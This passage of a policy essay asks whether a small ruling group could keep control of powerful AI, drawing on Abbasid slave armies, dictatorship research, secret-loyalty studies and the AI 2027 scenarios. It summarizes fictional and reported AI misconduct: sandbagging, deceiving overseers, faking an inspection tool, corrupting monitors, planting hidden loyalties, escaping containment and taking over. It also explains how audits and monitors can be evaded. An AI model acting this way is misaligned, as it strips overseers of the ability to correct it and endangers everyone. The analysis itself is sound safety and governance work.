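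It is harder to keep outsiders independent of the ruler. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to the permanent examiners that regulators place in large banks. A bank examiner can write an unwelcome report because the bank can't dismiss them and because courts and a legislature back the regulator. If the bank also controlled the regulator, the courts and the legislature, the examiner would in effect be its employee.

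The ten could try to bind themselves in other ways. They might require nine members' consent to dismiss an inspector. This would protect inspectors as long as the ten distrusted one another enough to value a neutral party, but not if one member came to dominate the rest. They might have findings sent automatically to thousands of people before any of the ten could suppress them. That is hard to undo, but a ruler would be reluctant to tell potential rebels that the system running the police had a fault. Or they might arrange for AI systems to stop working unless inspectors regularly renewed their approval. The inspectors would then hold real power, and the ten would be tempted to appoint only loyal people.

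All these arrangements last only as long as the ten choose to respect them. That could be long enough to catch many faults, since the ten would gain from most reports. The danger comes when inspectors recommend shutting down something the ten depend on. Inspectors who had seen a colleague dismissed might then keep quiet, as Chinese officials did after Mao purged Peng Dehuai.

### The checks that exist now

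On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. Only the auditors come from outside the company. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*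 (2026).

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff, can see much more than an auditor who arrives at the end. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument. But the argument fits the facts, because most of the agents involved ran a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

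In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block METR's findings, and that METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need approval to publish. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

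Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, as does OpenAI, which signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

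### Which checks would survive

Embedded evaluators are useful now partly because expelling them would embarrass a company in front of customers, legislators and competitors. A company that no longer needed to care about any of these groups could expel the evaluators with little consequence. The accord would be weaker still, because it relies on the companies' goodwill and the president's attention. If the president belonged to the controlling group, the accord would be an agreement among the group's own members.

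Legal powers would remain useful for longer against a company that dominated the industry but did not control the state. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. Such powers would be of little use against a group that also controlled the state. The commission's chairman is already a vice chair of the government's new Super Intelligence Force, whose tasks include keeping America ahead in AI.

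Foreign victims and governments would be the hardest for the group to silence. OpenAI had to answer to an Australian parliament that had no say over its American operations, and it sent a senior executive to Sydney. A group that ruled only the United States might ignore such a summons, but its agents would still set off alarms in systems it did not own, and foreign companies could publish what they found. The group would lose this source of warnings if it ruled the whole world, or if its agents became good enough to break in undetected.

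## Rulers who delegate force: the Abbasid caliphs and their guard

A ruler who learns that the AI system running the police is disobedient still needs someone able to shut it down. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled a Muslim empire from Iraq after 750, lost the ability to restrain their own soldiers in the ninth century. They replaced a quarrelsome army with Turkish slave soldiers who depended on them for everything, and less than thirty years later officers of the new army murdered a caliph in his palace.

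### How the guard took over

After the caliph Harun al-Rashid died in 809, two of his sons fought a long civil war over the throne. The historian Hugh Kennedy (2004), in *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire*, infers that the dynasty then wanted a more reliable army. Rivalries inside the old army had helped to cause the war, and many of its most important members had opposed the winner, al-Ma'mun.

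Al-Ma'mun's younger brother al-Mu'tasim began buying Turkish slaves from Central Asia while still a prince. When he became caliph in 833, they formed the core of his army. Pipes's *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery* defines military slavery as a system that acquires slaves, trains them in an organised way and employs them as professional soldiers. Historians disagree about how long the Turks remained slaves. According to Macmillan's textbook *The Abbasid Caliphate, 750–936*, the caliphs wanted an army loyal to them alone, and they freed the Turks and paid them a salary.

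Such loyalty had precedents. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* retells a story from the civil war about a commander whose army had fled. He told his remaining slaves and freedmen to save themselves. They replied that he had freed them and made them rich. Then they crippled their own horses so that they could not escape, and attacked on foot beside him.

In Baghdad the new troops and the inhabitants often fought. The townspeople thought the soldiers brutal, and Novák (1995) writes in *Die „Samarra'-Zeit" als Wendepunkt der islamischen Geschichte* that the caliph felt threatened. In 836 he moved the capital up the Tigris to Samarra. Gordon (2001) describes in *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords* how the caliphs settled the Turks there with land grants and public offices. The army restored the caliph's authority in Egypt, defeated the Byzantines at Amorion and later subdued Armenia.

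Al-Mu'tasim's soldiers obeyed him as long as he lived. Pipes, in *Turks in Early Muslim Service*, dates their control of the central government to shortly after his death in 842. In 847 Turkish generals helped choose al-Mutawakkil as caliph. He later recruited other troops to reduce their power and ordered the seizure of estates belonging to Wasif, a leading general. In 861 a group of Turkish officers killed him inside the palace grounds, and the next four reigns were short. Al-Tabari, who was alive at the time, recorded the killing in *Incipient Decline*.

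| Caliph | Reign | How the reign ended |
|---|---|---|
| al-Muntasir | 861–862 | He died after six months, possibly of poison |
| al-Musta'in | 862–866 | He fled to Baghdad, lost a civil war against the troops in Samarra and abdicated |
| al-Mu'tazz | 866–869 | Officers deposed him after he failed to pay the troops |
| al-Muhtadi | 869–870 | He tried to restore the caliph's authority, and Turkish troops killed him |

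Kennedy's explanation is that the soldiers, unlike earlier salaried armies, had no means of support except the state. They could not tolerate a ruler who looked likely to dismiss them, as al-Mutawakkil did, or who ran out of money, as al-Mu'tazz did. Even a brief shortage of cash could turn into a political crisis.

After 870 the dynasty partly recovered. The prince al-Muwaffaq and his son, the later caliph al-Mu'tadid, led troops in person and kept them obedient, although the two men's authority reached little further than Iraq. In 908 officials chose the boy al-Muqtadir as caliph, after one of them had advised against anyone who had political experience or knew what other people owned. By al-Muqtadir's death in 932 the caliph's power had shrunk to Baghdad, and in 935 a general took what remained of it. The Buyids, a family of commanders from northern Iran, took Baghdad in 945 and ruled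 there while the caliph kept his title.

### Why nobody could defend the caliph

Before the civil war, a caliph in trouble could turn to the princes of his family, who governed provinces and led campaigns, or to great families from Basra, Kufa and the Arab tribes. These families had their own followers and usually had an interest in keeping them loyal to him. Under the new system, Kennedy writes, most princes stayed in the palaces, and men without local ties ran the government from the capital. The Turks had no relatives or inherited land in the empire's heartlands, so the population had no stake in the army or in the regime it served.

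Al-Mu'tasim had chosen the Turks because they served no one but him. As the other forces dwindled, however, the caliph was left with no other soldiers. Because the guard depended on him, it had a strong interest in who was caliph, and its monopoly on force allowed it to decide. Al-Musta'in found other defenders in 865, when the governor and townspeople of Baghdad took his side, but they held out for less than a year.

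A guard's loyalty is more expensive when no other troops can oppose it. Suppose a successful coup is worth 100 to a guard commander and a failed one leaves him with nothing. If other troops would defeat him four times out of five, he gains by staying loyal as long as his position is worth more than 20. If no other troops could stop him and he would succeed nine times out of ten, his position has to be worth more than 90. A ruler who lets rival regiments decline therefore has to pay the remaining one much more, and the caliphs had to find the money while they were losing provinces that paid taxes.

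The officers replaced individual caliphs but kept the dynasty and never tried to abolish the caliphate, because they needed somebody with a recognised right to rule who would pay them.

Other dynasties had similar trouble. The Samanids, who ruled in Central Asia and eastern Iran, hoped Turkish slave troops would counterbalance the landowners who resisted their policies. According to *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI*, an Encyclopaedia Iranica entry on slavery in Iran, slave soldiers murdered one Samanid ruler in 914, and slave generals deliberately broke up the state at the end of the tenth century. But rulers kept buying such armies for hundreds of years, which suggests that free soldiers were not reliably more loyal. The army that al-Mu'tasim replaced had split in a civil war.

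### Svolik on repression and the army

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, describes the same difficulty in modern dictatorships. Police and secret services handle everyday repression, but they are too few to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so a dictator may need the army. Svolik argues that the weapons and privileges that let soldiers crush the opposition also let them act against the dictator. Keeping the army weak reduces that danger but leaves the dictator less able to put down mass protests.

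Svolik describes three situations.

- Where the dictator does not need the army, or accepts the risk of doing without it, he keeps full control of it. Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept their army small, underequipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed Ben Ali's police in the winter of 2010–11, the army chief refused to help, and Ben Ali fled.
- Where the threat from the public is extreme, the army gets whatever it asks for. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied because it expected a coup otherwise.
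- Between these extremes, each side tests how far the other will go. Svolik calls this brinkmanship, because both sides would rather avoid an open coup but may stumble into one.

Svolik uses this to predict in *Contracting on Violence* (2013) that open military intervention is most likely when the threat from the public is moderate, because an army with little importance cannot intervene and an all-important one gets its way without doing so. His data on military interventions in many countries support the prediction.

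Relying on the secret police instead of the army doesn't remove the problem. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model security agencies whose job is to stop opponents from organising, and find that these agencies can also use their political influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power from the ruler.

In Tunisia, Ben Ali could keep his army weak because he governed through other people. The ten rulers in the opening example could not keep their AI systems weak in the same way, since those systems would also run the rest of the state. They might still keep control, because soldiers gain bargaining power only if they want something, and an AI system may want nothing for itself.

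### Soldiers who would not refuse

This possibility is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which argues that AI could let a small group seize and hold a state. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order or carry it out slowly, but developers could train the AI systems that replace them to be loyal to one person. If Ben Ali had commanded such a force, no general could have refused his orders.

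On this view the Abbasid case is a poor guide, because al-Mu'tasim's plan failed for reasons that don't apply to software. His soldiers cared about their salaries, estates and sons, and their commanders competed for power. An AI system has such motives only if training produced them. In the calculation above, a system without aims of its own would gain nothing from a coup, so it would stay loyal without reward, however strong it was.

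The argument assumes that developers can give a system the loyalty they intend. If training produces some other aim, the ruler may be worse off than the caliphs were. Wasif would probably have been content with his estates, whereas the ten might not know their system's aim or be willing to satisfy it. Such a system would also have a reason to avoid correction, much as the Turks feared dismissal. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on tampering with AI models, lists misaligned AI as a possible attacker that could be retrained, modified or decommissioned if caught. Uuk and colleagues' review found that the evidence for such motives is thin so far.

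One commenter on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people who stage a coup with AI have to trust it to seize power and can't easily use other humans to control it at the same time, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power for itself. But the commenter also argued that if an AI took over a country on somebody's orders and then handed it to that person, this would be evidence that the AI was aligned.

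A handover of power is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned system would be patient. Suppose again that the ten start from a 10% chance of misalignment, and that an aligned system would always hand over power. If a misaligned one would do so half the time, seeing the handover should lower their estimate to about 5%. If it would do so nine times out of ten, because it expected a better opportunity later, their estimate should fall only to about 9%. The victories that al-Mu'tasim's soldiers won for him may likewise have been weak evidence of their loyalty.

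### Secret loyalties

An AI system might also be loyal to somebody other than the ruler. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. The team's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

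Such loyalties can be narrow or broad. A narrow one is triggered only by a particular signal, such as a password, and leads to one fixed action. Soldiers who would turn on the caliph when their general gave a certain word would have had this kind. A model with a broad loyalty looks for opportunities in everything it does and uses its own judgement about how to help.

The evidence so far concerns narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician under certain conditions, and auditors who could study only the models' behaviour mostly failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce a broad loyalty. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI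 called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If xAI was right, the case does not meet the definition, but a model that defers to its owner by accident looks much the same from the outside as one designed to do so.

Kwon and colleagues examine four kinds of check for disloyal models and find weaknesses in each. People who inspect training data can miss a loyalty that spreads through harmless-looking text. Models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may struggle to tell loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about them. Monitors can limit a disloyal model to small actions, but someone with access to training could corrupt the monitor too. In one experiment, a few dozen altered training examples were enough to corrupt a safety filter.

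Still, a secret loyalty is easier to look for than misalignment in general, because it has to favour somebody. Testers can compare how a model treats one person with how it treats similar people when their interests are at stake. The ten could run this test for each of themselves, their staff and every rival they could name. They could not use it to look for an aim that nobody chose, because they would have no particular person to test for.

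### Who trains the ruler's AI

Slave soldiers were often loyal to the man who had bought and trained them, who was not always the ruler. Sebüktigin, who founded the Ghaznavid empire in the late tenth century, had been a slave in the guard of Alptigin, the Samanids' commander-in-chief. The Samanids paid for an army whose men owed their careers to a general, and the Ghaznavids took over much of the Samanids' territory.

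Whoever trains and updates the ten's AI systems would hold a similar position. The ten would give the orders, but the trainers would determine how the systems interpreted those orders and whose orders came first. If the trainers are human, the main danger is that one person would seize control. An engineer might secretly train the systems to be loyal to him, or one of the ten might order this for his own benefit. The group would then lose power, but a person would still control the systems.

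AI already does part of this work, according to Anthropic's figures. *AI Integrity* describes a misaligned AI system as having the same direct access to training data and equipment as a disloyal employee. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, writes in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that once AI matches human experts at AI research and does nearly all of it, a secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. A misaligned model could pass on its own aim in the same way, and the ten would lose control even if every soldier stayed at his post.

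Planting a secret loyalty in a model works only if trainers can reliably give it the goals they choose, whereas loss of control assumes that they can't. In a reply to a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, one of the team said that he had in mind a period in which developers were fairly good at setting a model's goals, and that he was unsure whether people could control superintelligent AI at all. If training is reliable, the ten should worry most about the people who do it, but if it is unreliable, a usurper's AI might disobey the usurper too.

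The agenda recommends that companies trust nobody, including executives, with access to training by default. The ten could require several members to approve every change to a model, making it harder for one member to plant a loyalty alone. But they would still depend on specialists or AI systems to tell them what a change did. They would also have to decide what happens when a member dies. Al-Mu'tasim's soldiers were loyal to him personally, and his successors could not take their obedience for granted. A model trained to obey ten named people would need new instructions each time the group changed, and whoever wrote those instructions could choose the next ruler.

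### A slave corps that never took over

The Safavid shahs of Iran ran a similar system for much longer without losing control of it. Their first army was the Qizilbash, Turkmen tribes whose support had brought the dynasty to power. Between 1540 and 1553, Shah Tahmasp I brought back large numbers of Georgian, Armenian and Circassian captives from four campaigns in the Caucasus. Shah Abbas I, who ruled from 1588 to 1629, formed these men and their sons into a royal corps, gave them special training and paid them directly from his treasury. More of them were captured than bought, but otherwise the plan was close to al-Mu'tasim's. By 1598, a Georgian from the corps commanded the whole army.

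Encyclopaedia Iranica cites two French travellers of the later seventeenth century, one of whom put the corps at 10,000 men and the other at 18,000. The corps served one shah after another, and it was an invading Afghan army that took the dynasty's capital in 1722.

The most likely explanation is that the slave corps never became the only force. Abbas wanted it as a counterweight to the Qizilbash, who still had their own soldiers, and he also had musketeers who were mostly native Iranians. A slave general who killed the shah would have had to fight the other forces. This is an inference from how the army was organised, and the shahs may also have had abler commanders or better finances than the Abbasids.

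The ten could copy Abbas by keeping some human troops and several AI systems trained by separate teams. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly advises governments to buy AI from more than one company and to get their testing tools from another supplier. The ten would also need the separate systems to report or resist one another. The Qizilbash and the slave corps did so because they competed for the shah's favour. AI systems without ambitions would have no such rivalry, while ambitious ones might fight, as the old Abbasid army had.

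Human troops would be the surest check on an AI police force, because no training fault could affect both. As long as the police worked, they would also protect the ten from the troops. If the police failed, the ten would depend entirely on the soldiers, who could then demand whatever they wanted.

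## A small committee over superintelligence: the two endings of AI 2027

No ruler has had to decide whether to switch off an AI system that ran most of his affairs, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a decision in a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the small committee that comes to govern its AI. In one ending, the committee loses everything to its AI systems. In the other, it slows AI development, keeps control and ends up in command of most of the world.

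### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that each step in a chain of events makes sense given the one before, and it gives critics something specific to dispute. It can't show that the whole chain is likely, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their story guesswork. Its timeline is roughly the one they found most likely, but their footnotes give a somewhat later median date for AI that matches people. They compare forecasting the strategy of AI that surpasses the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A sympathetic critic of the team's 2026 sequel wrote in *Plan A by AI 2040* that such stories, like most science fiction, tend to make the future seem more understandable than it will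 be.

The first ending of AI 2027, in which AI takes over, is closer to a forecast than the second, so the two deserve different weight. The team reached the first by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome, and found it harder because they had to get there from a bad starting point. It is their best guess about how people might get through despite that start.

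### What the committee knows when it votes

By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly fifty times as fast. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity, while an older, weaker model, Agent-3, monitors it. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks far more than for honesty. It aims to keep advancing AI research, treats the company's rules as a nuisance, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

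OpenBrain's staff see only hints of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it does better on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work, but the probes often raise false alarms. The safety team has also deliberately built deceptive models and found that its methods would probably miss deception.

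In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of several government employees and the company's leaders. The story doesn't list the members, but ten of them vote.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company, because the entire project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the decision.

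The committee members can't judge the evidence themselves, and few of their advisers can. The secure part of the project has 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials, but only ten of the staff are alignment researchers.

Given what the committee knows, a vote to continue isn't absurd. Suppose its members think there is a 30% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, that a slowdown would fix it, and that losing to AI would be as bad as losing to China. They should slow down only if they think the chance that this would let China win is below 30%. A secure monopolist wouldn't face that risk, so even a 1% chance of misalignment could justify a slowdown.

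### If the committee continues

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain changes Agent-4's rules and retrains it a little. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When staff ask about this research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations. The company's leaders ignore further warnings from the safety team.

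From November, the committee depends on AI for its information about AI. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the members and hides it from them. It builds a fake tool for inspecting AI systems, which gives accurate results in every test case but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Agent-2, a much weaker model, does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5. OpenBrain keeps this system while giving Agent-5 more freedom to run infrastructure, lobby the government and help the military.

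China, now three months behind, fears both American power and misaligned AI, so it offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. The president refuses because America is winning. The October vote was based on the assumption that a pause would give China the lead, but a month later China wanted a pause too.

By December senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. AI 2027 describes this as the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, although they could probably still have switched the system off. Over the next two years most people see only good news, including cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves both systems. In 2030 the system that enforces the treaty kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

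### If the committee slows down

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times the alignment expertise it had before. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from successive weeks and ask each one the same detailed questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. With the help of an AI lie detector, the researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it meant to use to control its successor, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

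OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, but staff can see what it is planning. They try many training methods and compare the results with the goals they intended. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which shares those goals, and they use it to oversee a stronger successor.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and the government restores it by concentrating power further. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the five American projects trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

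Some members fantasise about taking over the world. To guard against this, the committee requires all members to approve any change to the AI's rules and lets each member read the others' conversations with it. These safeguards limit what one member can do to the others, but do little to reveal the AI's goals.

Even this ending depends on a gamble that Safer-4 is aligned. In April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more capable than any human, and AI systems have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. If it is misaligned, the staff won't find out until it is too late. Some of them beg for more time, but the company carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. In 2030 a coup that AI systems helped plan brings down the Chinese government, and most countries join a world government under American control. An appendix leaves open whether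 the committee returns its power to democratic institutions or keeps it for good.

### What the second ending assumes

Both endings start with the same people, the same misaligned system and a rival two months behind. The second depends on a different vote and on alignment being solvable in about three months. If alignment took longer, the cautious committee would still lose control, just later than the reckless one did. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the second ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and they don't recommend it as a plan.

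Kokotajlo was blunter in July 2026, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that solving alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). One reason is that a capable, misaligned system may hide its faults until it no longer has to, so developers can't just fix each problem as it appears. They might also have to stop and restart training several times before they reach superintelligence, and those delays add up. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, though a billion trustworthy AI researchers might manage it in a few years. On these estimates, the committee in the second ending was very lucky.

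The committee's members would also struggle to tell which ending they were living in. AI 2027 describes life in 2028 under Agent-5 and under Safer-4 in almost the same words. In both endings, AI manages the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced.

### A chief executive who takes over

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a companion story from the AI Futures Project, ends with one man in charge. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but can't easily check which goals it has, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power.

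The chief executive of OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He consults a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. In August 2027 he pretends to investigate spies, and a few compliant employees give him the access he lacks. He disables some monitors, and copies of Agent-3 train the company's models to serve him in secret.

The government sets up its Oversight Committee later that year, when Agent-4 is already loyal to the chief executive. Several members think about seizing more power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Rival companies demand audits, but by then Agent-5 can hack the auditors' tools, so the auditors find nothing. The chief executive eventually rules from behind a powerless president, and the committee has lost control of its AI systems to him, not to the systems themselves.

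The team puts the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, if AI itself does not take over. They acknowledge a tension between their first two assumptions, since it is hard to see how developers could make sure an AI has the intended goals without being able to check them. They also point out that an AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from outside as one that is using him, so he would need unreasonable confidence to go ahead, which they hope might deter people from trying.

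The same committee appears in all three stories, with three different results.

| Story | Who formally holds authority | Lead over rivals | Does the AI have the goals its trainers intend? | Who ends up in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, committee continues | Committee of ten | Two months over China, later three | No | AI systems |
| *AI 2027*, committee slows down | Committee of ten, later 10 to 20 | Two months, then none, then regained with five times China's computing power | Yes, after about three months of work | The committee |
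| CEO takeover | The president and a committee | Three to six months over American rivals | Yes, but the chief executive chose them | One man |

These endings depend on whether the AI is aligned, not on the size of the group that controls it. Committees of about the same size lose to AI in one story and command most of the world in another, while a single chief executive who relies on AI more heavily than either committee keeps power. If Agent-4 had shared the reckless committee's goals, that committee would have stayed in charge, and if the training of the chief executive's AI had failed, it would eventually have turned on him.

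A larger lead gives a group more time to spend on safety, but it also leaves fewer rivals strong enough to resist the group afterwards. The extra time helps only if the group spends it on safety, and in the race ending the committee votes to continue rather than slow down, despite being two months ahead. The AI 2027 team says a takeover by one company would be harder if several companies stayed close together.

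These comparisons don't prove that group size is unimportant in reality, because the writers chose the assumptions behind each ending. A larger group might be better at noticing trouble or worse at acting on it, and AI 2027 explores neither possibility in much depth.

### Could the committee have asked for more help?

In the second ending, outside researchers arrive only after the committee votes. But the experiment that exposed Agent-4, questioning isolated copies and comparing their answers, could mostly have been done before the vote. A divided committee could have suspended Agent-4 for two weeks, invited a few dozen experts to run the experiment, and voted with much better evidence.

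The story suggests some reasons why it might not. Two weeks is about a quarter of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Outsiders also need vetting, because Chinese spies have already stolen one of the company's models. But none of this makes the test impossible, and the outsiders in the second ending settle the question quickly.

Companies in 2026 have been more open to outsiders than OpenBrain was. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic. But outsiders can help only if there is something to find, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a system like Agent-4 would never be caught. A committee would then have no reason to hold a vote.

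### How the forecast has held up

The AI Futures Project's timeline has moved later. *AI 2027* puts a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 and superintelligence in the first half of 2028. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. *AI 2040*, the project's sequel, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, about two years later than in the original.

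Some of the earlier part of AI 2027 looks more accurate. In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic progress at the leading company by 50% in early 2026. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is in the same range, though it measures benchmark scores.

The Hugging Face breach fits the story less well. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought misaligned AI probably wouldn't try to escape, because a system that waited would gain more trust. OpenAI's agents broke out a year before Agent-4 appears in the story, and they carelessly left plenty of evidence. Real committees may therefore get clearer warnings than the fictional one did, at least until AI systems become better at hiding.

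Kokotajlo's reputation also rests on a scenario he wrote in 2021, in which, by his team's account, he predicted chatbots, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) praises his "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025, but its writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Accurate forecasts of the pace of technology are also only weak evidence that he can predict how a committee would vote.

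### Spreading power instead

*AI 2040* presents the team's recommendation, Plan A, in which nobody gets the kind of power the committee had. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each can verify what the other is doing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely.

Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's four principles.

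1. Governments buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself.
2. Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research, though customers' conversations stay private.
3. AI spreads widely, and other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible".
4. Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power.

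Openness and delay would let others catch up without a separate programme to help them. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause development at AI that outperforms top human experts, and the pause could last as long as alignment remained unsolved. Many developers would then have the time that a secure monopolist is supposed to have, and outsiders could still spot their mistakes. The plan depends on governments keeping a deal, whereas a monopolist only has to restrain itself.

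The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

A reader of the team's announcement objected that a government that took superintelligence seriously would take over the companies. It could use the Defense Production Act, as the president does in *AI 2027*, and voters who dislike AI companies might welcome the takeover. If the reader is right, the deal might leave two state monopolies, each controlled by a small group. The two could still check each other, but their citizens would have less protection.

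Another critic, on the forum version of *AI 2040*, argued that researchers might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research. A member of the team replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims, but he was open to stricter measures if they had political support. Another commenter pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, both could use it in secret. Secrecy would produce the small, unchecked groups the plan tries to prevent.

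Others would prefer Plan S, a shutdown of advanced AI development meant to last decades, which the team says might even be better than Plan A. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes their view that the choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether building somewhat more capable AI early on would help with safety. If the deal is likely to collapse, they favour using the time to make progress with AI's help.

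Plan A also ends with people handing most decisions to AI. In a reply on the Alignment Forum version of *AI 2040*, a team member said that the AI systems might by then be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that letting them try was basically the right move. He agreed that making them that competent might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Many countries and companies would take part in the hand-off, after years of open research, but like the staff who approved Safer-4, they would have to trust systems whose work they could no longer fully check.

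## Whether rulers lose power to obedient AI: the gradual disempowerment debate

In the AI Futures Project's stories, the committee loses power when its AI systems have goals of their own or serve somebody else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose power even to obedient systems. They think AI could gradually take over the running of economies, states and culture, even if no system plots against anyone and each does roughly what its owner asked. They say aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. If they are right, the ten rulers could solve alignment and still end up as figureheads.

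### Why states and economies need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why institutions serve people, and they consider the second the stronger influence. The first is that people steer institutions on purpose when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. The second is that institutions can't work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

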